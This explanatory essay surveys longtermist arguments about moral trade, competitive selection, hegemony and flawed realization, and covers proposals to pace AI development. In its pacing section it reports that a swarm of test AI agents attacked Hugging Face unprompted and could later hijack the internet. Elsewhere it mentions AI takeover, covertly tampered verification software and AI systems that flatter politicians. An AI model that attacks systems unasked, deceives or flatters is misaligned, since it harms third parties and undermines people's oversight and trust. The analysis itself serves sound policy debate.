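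Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that groups with different values may all expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. That gives both governments a reason to agree while either might still lose, but a government that had already won would have much less reason to share.

Threats could undo the gains from trade. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Bob is worse off whether or not he gives in. Decent people may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they own to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

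The table gives MacAskill and Moorhouse's judgement of whether trade would lead to a mostly great future, depending on which moral view is correct.

| If the correct view is that | Without carried-out threats | With some carried-out threats |
|---|---|---|
| value has a ceiling, and harms weigh about as much as benefits | likely | likely |
| value has a ceiling, and harms weigh much more | likely | unlikely |
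| value has a ceiling, and harms add up separately | likely | unlikely |
| value has no ceiling, so each extra galaxy adds more | unlikely | unlikely |

In the third row, a large civilization would reach the maximum amount of good and after that add only harm. The judgements in the last row would improve if the correct view happened to combine well with its rivals.

MacAskill estimates that harms should weigh 4 to 10 times as much as benefits. If resources could produce harms and benefits equally well, the harm would cancel all the good once threats consumed 20 per cent of resources at the lower weight, or 9 per cent at the higher. A hegemon could probably prevent threats more easily than a dozen rival powers could, so concentrated power would remove one danger to moral trade, but it would also leave few potential trading partners.

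### Would competition decide?

Nearly everyone's ancestors became farmers, although probably few people would have chosen this for humanity. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over it. In *Will humanity choose its future?*, Assadi (2023) calls a future evolutionary if competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen.

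AI systems that copy and modify themselves might similarly become more and more devoted to work and lose every trait that did not help them compete. Assadi mentions Bostrom's extreme case, in which they lose consciousness because it is no use to them. Space settlers who spent resources on anything except producing more settlers might gradually lose ground to those who did not.

Technological maturity would make such a future more likely in one way. Rapid invention keeps changing which practices give an advantage, so selection seldom runs to completion. Once invention ended, it could. A group that began as 1 per cent of the population and grew 1 per cent a year faster than everyone else would be the majority after about 460 years and 99.5 per cent after 1,000. With an advantage of only 0.1 per cent a year, it would take about 4,600 years to become the majority, which is still very short compared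 with a million years.

Assadi identifies three safeguards, any one of which could prevent this outcome. A world government could ban harmful practices that spread only because they win. Separate powers could restrain themselves by agreement, as fishers in Alanya, Turkey, did in the 1970s when they drew lots for fishing spots and moved one spot along each day. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that a group could safely ignore its competitors, as some remote islanders could before ocean-going ships arrived. If competition always wins without these safeguards, and humanity does not die out first, then

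P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong agreement, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

If each safeguard has a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones failed, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5 per cent. If each has an 80 per cent chance, the minimum is 0.8 per cent. The formula gives only a minimum because a world government could exist and still fail to control competition.

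One reply is that people with unusual values need not lose, because they could compete as ruthlessly as everyone else for now and pursue their values once they were safe from attack. Patient people might gain ground, because they save more and their wealth grows faster. But their rivals may be patient too, and people with terrible ideologies can also be patient. A group that acted ruthlessly for thousands of years might also forget the values it had planned to pursue.

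Another reply is that AI systems could enforce agreements between rival powers, but only if neither side had secretly tampered with the systems. Assadi describes a 2015 contest to write software for checking nuclear warheads under a disarmament treaty that looked harmless but secretly cheated. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a real warhead, so that a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

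A hegemon would be a world government, so states would stop competing while it ruled. If it still ruled after a thousand years, its founders' choices could still matter, and an American world could be very different from a Chinese one. If it fell after a century and rivals competed from then on, the surviving differences would mostly be ones that gave no advantage, such as the language people spoke. Assadi points out that even a million years of world government would be only a tiny fraction of the time before Earth becomes uninhabitable.

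### Would technology settle who holds power?

Once nothing was left to invent, the balance between attack and defence would never change again. That balance would depend on physics, and it might determine whether one power survived or many, regardless of how humanity reached technological maturity.

Physics would not determine which powers survived. If defence were easier than attack, the first owners of star systems could keep them. MacAskill adds, in *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, that even if they later sold or gave some away, the final division would still depend heavily on the original one. If attack were easier, one power might rule in either history, but whether it was based in Washington or Beijing would depend on who was ahead at the time.

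The order in which weapons arrive could also lead to an outcome that the final balance of weapons would not. Assadi's *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* assumes that a mature civilization would be safe and stable but that some sequences of discovery on the way there are dangerous. One example is a shield against nuclear missiles. If only one nuclear power had a shield, it might be able to conquer the world, whereas if every country had one, conventional forces would matter more. A country that won with this temporary advantage could then stop others from building the defences that would have kept them independent.

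Technology might also determine how a hegemon governs. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider whether liberal values spread because societies that held them did better economically in the industrial age. If so, the same mature technology might push both hegemons towards the same institutions. But they see no reason to expect the trend to continue once human labour has no economic value. A hegemon would also have no richer neighbour to copy or fear. Technology would push the hegemons more strongly towards the same institutions if small groups could make weapons able to destroy civilization, since any government that survived would then have to watch people closely. Both hegemons might become surveillance states, but one might look only for weapons while the other also punished criticism.

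A reader of MacAskill's post objected that no single culture could keep its lead across many star systems, because messages cannot travel faster than light. If people spread at a tenth of the speed of light, the farthest settlements would be 100 light-years away after 1,000 years, and a message from Earth and its reply would take 200 years. This delay is a good reason to expect distant settlements to drift apart culturally unless the settlers take AI enforcers with them. But how each settlement changed could still depend on which hegemon had founded it.

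### Flawed realization

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom described the case in which the manner of arrival matters most. He called it a flawed realization, in which humanity "reaches technological maturity but in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed". By "dismally" he meant that civilization could achieve only a small part of the value that would otherwise have been possible, and by "irremediably" that nobody could feasibly fix this later. He classed this as an existential catastrophe, like extinction, even though the civilization might be rich, powerful and very long-lived.

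Bostrom described two ways a civilization could reach technological maturity and still turn out badly. In an unconsummated realization, the civilization never uses its mature technology for anything of much value. For example, machines that lack consciousness might replace human beings, leaving great wealth and nobody to enjoy it. In an ephemeral realization, the civilization starts well but cannot stay that way. For example, humanity might reach maturity divided into factions, after its last chance to unite had passed, and war or competition would gradually destroy what was good about its civilization.

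Whether people could avoid these outcomes depends on what shapes the long-run future. If free reflection leads everyone to good values, a flaw becomes permanent only if someone has blocked reflection or the power to act on it. If competition normally determines the outcome, the crucial choice is whether to restrain it before rival powers have spread too far to reach an agreement. If the final balance of weapons determines how many powers survive, people can still affect which powers those are and what they value.

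Either an American or a Chinese hegemon could cause a flawed realization. Suppose the American government had AI systems enforce a constitution that nobody could amend and that denied all rights to digital minds that could suffer. Suppose instead that the Chinese government dominated and kept firm control, but left the question of these rights open. After a thousand years, people in the Chinese world might have granted digital minds rights, while people in the American world would still be unable to. If the governments swapped policies, the result would be reversed.

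MacAskill uses the word viatopia for a society that can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Either hegemon could try to create one. A government that punishes criticism is less likely to try, so it matters which political system prevails. But an elected government that made its own convictions permanent could do just as much damage.

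## When the decisive choices would fall and who could affect them

A hegemon that wanted to guide the world towards a good future, or to make its own convictions permanent, could act before technological maturity. Civilization would pass several earlier points at which people could make decisions that later generations might find hard to undo.

| Moment | What people could settle then | Who could affect it beforehand |
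|---|---|---|
| AI systems do most AI research | whom the strongest systems obey | AI companies and their staff, governments, chip suppliers |
| One power gets far ahead | who can impose terms on everyone else | the leading governments and companies, and their allies |
| AI systems can enforce long-term promises | which rules bind later generations | lawmakers, treaty negotiators, whoever commands the armies |
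| Machines can claim resources in space | who owns most of what anyone will ever use | countries and companies with rockets, treaty negotiators |
| Technological maturity | nothing new, but inventions stop undoing earlier choices | whoever holds power by then |

The order could differ from the one in the table. Finnveden and colleagues think AI of roughly human ability could run an institution that keeps its purpose, so two governments might sign a binding treaty before either had gained a lead over the other.

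In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that machine learning researchers now influence companies by choosing where to work. They could together refuse to work for any company or government that crossed agreed limits, but they would lose most of this influence once AI could do their jobs. Chip suppliers would keep their influence for longer. MacAskill notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan hold essential parts of the supply chain, and new factories are slow to build.

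Developers also have to decide what an AI system does when its orders conflict. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a system that must obey both the US Constitution and the President, and ask how sure it should be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses. An employee might write the answer in an afternoon, and it could determine whether a president could use the system to stay in office illegally.

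MacAskill expects one country or coalition to end up far ahead, because a small lead grows quickly when progress is accelerating. He thinks a project that built superintelligence could become something like a world government without planning to. Its board would choose whose instructions the system followed, and the system might soon do nearly all the economy's work. The board would also decide whether to hand power back to everyone else.

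Once AI systems can enforce promises, people have to choose how long the promises last. MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries outside the United States to join. Its members started negotiating permanent agreements after five years, and these came into force four years later. MacAskill accepts that rivals might waste huge resources competing for influence each time a temporary agreement came up for renewal.

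Within the solar system, whoever first built a large industry in space could use about a billion times as much sunlight as reaches Earth, and could outgrow every rival without attacking any of them. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, sending a one-kilogram probe to each of the 10 billion galaxies within reach at 99 per cent of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. That is nearly nine million years of world energy use at the present rate, so a first mover would first need to build an enormous number of collectors in space. Ten such probes, enough for the nearest stars, would take only about three days of present world energy use. The harder part is building a machine that can copy itself on arrival, which nobody knows how to do.

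Technological maturity might come a few years after the first automated researchers or many thousands of years after, depending on how far technology can advance. A regime that can hold power for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, so MacAskill thinks the point of no return could come before anyone has the technology for permanent control. The claim that the coming decades are decisive is therefore about the period leading up to maturity, and people who waited for maturity before acting would probably find the main questions already settled.

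More people can influence the early choices, but those choices are less likely to last because they have to survive everything that follows. Suppose, for illustration, that an arrangement has a 70 per cent chance of lasting from each moment in the table to the next. An arrangement made when AI first did most AI research would then have a 24 per cent chance of reaching maturity intact, while one made when machines first claimed resources in space would have a 70 per cent chance.

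### Could the choices wait for better advice?

Many people who expect superintelligent AI think nobody needs to prepare for the decisive choices now. They argue that if the first superintelligence pursues its own goals, it will take over and no other preparation will matter. If it instead does what people ask, people can ask it how to share power or govern space, and get better answers than anyone could give today.

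MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. Someone who spends the next few years looking for new drugs by hand will mostly find what AI would soon have found anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also postpone most preparation for nanotechnology and for technology that shapes people's preferences.

Other dangers may arrive before the adviser. A group trying to seize a country could use AI of intermediate ability, and if it succeeded, the later superintelligence would work for that group. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI systems acting on their own. Taking over a country must be easier for AI systems that are helping people who already have a lot of power.

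Some opportunities to solve a problem also close long before the problem arrives, partly because early rules set precedents. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements about outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. But that treaty's ban on claiming territory in space has never faced a serious test, because no country has been able to hold any, and precedents may have much less influence once countries would gain by breaking them.

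Time lags are a stronger reason to start early. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not make the negotiators much faster. The US Food and Drug Administration has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and it met to consider Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. Presidents and chief executives usually serve several years, so if the critical phase lasted only a year, the people in office at the start would probably make most of the decisions. Voters and company boards would have to choose responsible people beforehand.

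Another opportunity, an agreement to share resources, exists only while nobody knows who will win, because a winner has nothing to gain by sharing. Philosophers say that people who choose rules without knowing what position they will have under them are behind a veil of ignorance. Suppose the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning a race to superintelligence and China a 20 per cent chance, and that each government values resources in proportion to their square root. Both then gain by agreeing in advance to divide the world's resources 80 to 20. The United States values its share at 0.89 of the whole prize, compared with 0.8 for the gamble, and China values its share at 0.45, compared with 0.2.

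It would be hard to make the winner keep the promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse say only that such a deal is possible "in principle at least". Each government would have to build the promise into its AI systems and let the other check them, which would require much of the technology they are racing to build. A government that wanted as many stars as possible for its own cause would also gain nothing from the deal, because a fifth of the resources would be worth exactly as much to it as a one-in-five chance of all of them.

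Even good advice helps only the people who get it and are willing to listen. Access might be limited to the leaders of AI companies or open to everyone. Rules on procurement and data privacy could keep officials from using systems that the public uses every day. Companies could also sell politicians AI systems that flatter them. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to decide now whether their systems should help a politician pursue narrow self-interest or refuse, since later systems may follow the same standard.

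The case for waiting is strongest for questions that need knowledge nobody has yet, such as what rights AI systems should have. But people can wait for advice only while a question stays open, and keeping it open may take early action. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary international ban on sending settlement probes beyond the solar system. The ban would have to be in force before anyone could launch one.

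### A decisive period and an influential one

A period is decisive if what happens in it settles much of the future, even if the people alive at the time can do little about it. MacAskill's 2020 paper on the hinge of history is about influence. One of its arguments against our being the most influential people ever is that influence has tended to grow as people have learned more, and should keep growing.

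If some power makes its order permanent, that trend ends. Someone who had saved for 200 years would be richer and wiser than we are but might be unable to change that order. So anyone who expects such an order this century has a reason to act before it comes, even if people in 2100 will understand the issues far better.

If the outcome depended on which of two rival companies happened to find a key algorithm first, the period would be decisive, but a voter or a diplomat might have no way to change the odds. People have more influence over questions that are still open and that few others are paying attention to. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, repeatedly singles out the Moon in the phrase "the Moon and other celestial bodies", although those other bodies hold vastly more resources. MacAskill reports a suggestion from Ord that new space laws could make travel beyond the solar system conditional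 on international agreement. Someone proposing that clause today might meet little resistance, because hardly anyone involved expects to need it.

Speed could increase this kind of influence, because a fast transition would raise many questions that no law or custom yet covers, and a few companies and governments would answer them. But speed also leaves less time to think. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times faster while people think at their usual speed. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

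Politics may be even slower. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

Speed would therefore increase the influence of people who were already in the right positions with plans ready, and reduce everyone else's. It would also make it more valuable to act in the years before the rush, but people understand less then. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that someone in 1925 who tried hard to predict the next century could not have come close to foreseeing many of its main challenges. The best time to act may be a fairly short period when AI is capable enough for people to see what the problems are but has not yet made human effort irrelevant.

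### A third of the uncertainty

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If the future is now equally likely to be excellent or worthless, a fall of a third might mean that a well-informed observer in 2100 would put the chance of an excellent future at about 79 per cent or about 21 per cent. It might also mean that there is a one-in-three chance that events will have settled the matter by then, and a two-in-three chance that the odds will still be even.

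MacAskill bases the figure on a series of judgements rather than a calculation. When he wrote, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of AGI at 77 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. He thinks AGI would more likely than not cause explosive technological progress. This would probably concentrate power, and it would give rulers strong reasons to secure their positions, since they might live indefinitely and would face repeated upheavals. If defence is easier than attack between star systems, the first owners could also keep what they claimed. He attributes most of the fall in variance to events like these rather than to extinction or AI takeover.

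MacAskill also argues that rulers habitually try to entrench themselves. Mary I of England burned Protestants at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, her half-sister Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed scores of Catholics. Because a successor can reverse a ruler's work this quickly, his estimate depends on AI making attempts at entrenchment succeed far more often than they have in the past.

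Variance would also fall if people discovered something that had been true all along, such as whether aliens will limit how far humanity can spread. Such a discovery would give no one anything new to influence, so checking the estimate would require separating the drops in variance caused by discoveries from those caused by events.

Even if the estimate is right, two-thirds of the variance remains for later centuries. If each century removed a third of what was left, this century would remove more than any other, but the next four together would remove slightly over half of the original total. The estimate is therefore better evidence that this century is unusually important than that it is the last chance.

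### Choosing the pace

All these estimates treat the speed of AI progress as given, but companies and governments can partly choose it. MacAskill argues that slowing the intelligence explosion could delay many pivotal moments at once. He sees two main obstacles. First, better software alone could speed up AI, and laws against writing it would be hard to enforce. Second, rival countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

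The dilemma is easier to escape if it repeats. Suppose each country gets 3 points a year if both go slowly and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 5 points that year, after which the other races too. Over five years, keeping the agreement earns 15 points and breaking it earns 9, so a country gains by breaking it only if the contest is nearly over. MacAskill thinks cooperation is feasible because spies would soon discover a rival's acceleration. He also thinks few leaders want to risk their positions on an economy that doubles every six months.

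But the calculation assumes that no country can win outright by cheating briefly. If research ran ten times faster than usual, a country that hid its acceleration for three months would gain the equivalent of two and a half years of progress. MacAskill thinks limits on physical things, such as the number of chips or power stations built each year, would be easier to monitor than limits on software. He also considers letting one country or coalition get so far ahead that it could slow down alone without losing its lead, but warns that this could leave one extremely powerful entity in charge. This approach would slow progress towards maturity but make a decisive lead more likely.

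In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that a swarm of agents OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

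He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. By 2026 he believed that another year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that the governments of those countries then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. His reasons concern accidents and loss of control more than who will hold power in the long run, although he added that society needed time to decide how to use the technology.

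Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with him and said that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so (Tech Trenches blog, *Same Song, New Ticker*). At the end of November, he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including a "speed limit" on AI that builds better AI. Anthropic also postponed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks and was moving technical staff to safety and security (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*).

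The proposed law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Anthropic had adopted a 14-day wait. If each generation doubled the speed of AI research, a 90-day wait would allow at most four doublings a year, a 16-fold gain, and a 60-day wait would allow six, a 64-fold gain. A 14-day wait would allow 26 doublings, a 67-million-fold gain, so other delays, such as the time it takes to train a model, would limit progress long before the wait did. A company could get around any waiting period by making bigger improvements between generations.

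### Objections to pacing

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the media scholar Dave Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His objection is particularly serious if a lead could become permanent, since whoever sets the pace would affect who was ahead at the critical moment. Amodei partly agrees. He says nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, and he wants the rules to be compulsory.

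The Tech Trenches post doubts that outsiders could verify any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or would see the new one, and the company decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in October, and it kept putting new models on sale. The post accepts that the delay was probably real, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

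Evaluators inside the companies could check such claims. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Mowshowitz also questions why Amodei rejects a complete pause as "infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues partly that authoritarian states might get ahead, but that would not apply to a pause that included them. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would still apply, but Mowshowitz finds little argument for that belief. Some politicians want to go further than pacing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

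Governments may not cooperate either. Alberto's blog post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump refused to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. China had some reason for suspicion, since Amodei wanted to combine a slowdown with tighter limits on selling it chips. The United States and China did agree in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but that is much easier than agreeing on how fast to develop AI.

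Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's proposal but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them might reduce misuse, but it would hardly slow the approach to technological maturity, because companies would still use their AI systems internally to speed up research. It could also concentrate power further, since only the companies would have the strongest systems.

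The value of a delay depends on what people could do with it. An extra year might be enough to find and fix many faults in AI systems, as Amodei hopes. International institutions take longer to set up. Intelsat's members took nine years to get from interim agreements to permanent ones, even though the agreements only covered how to run a satellite system.
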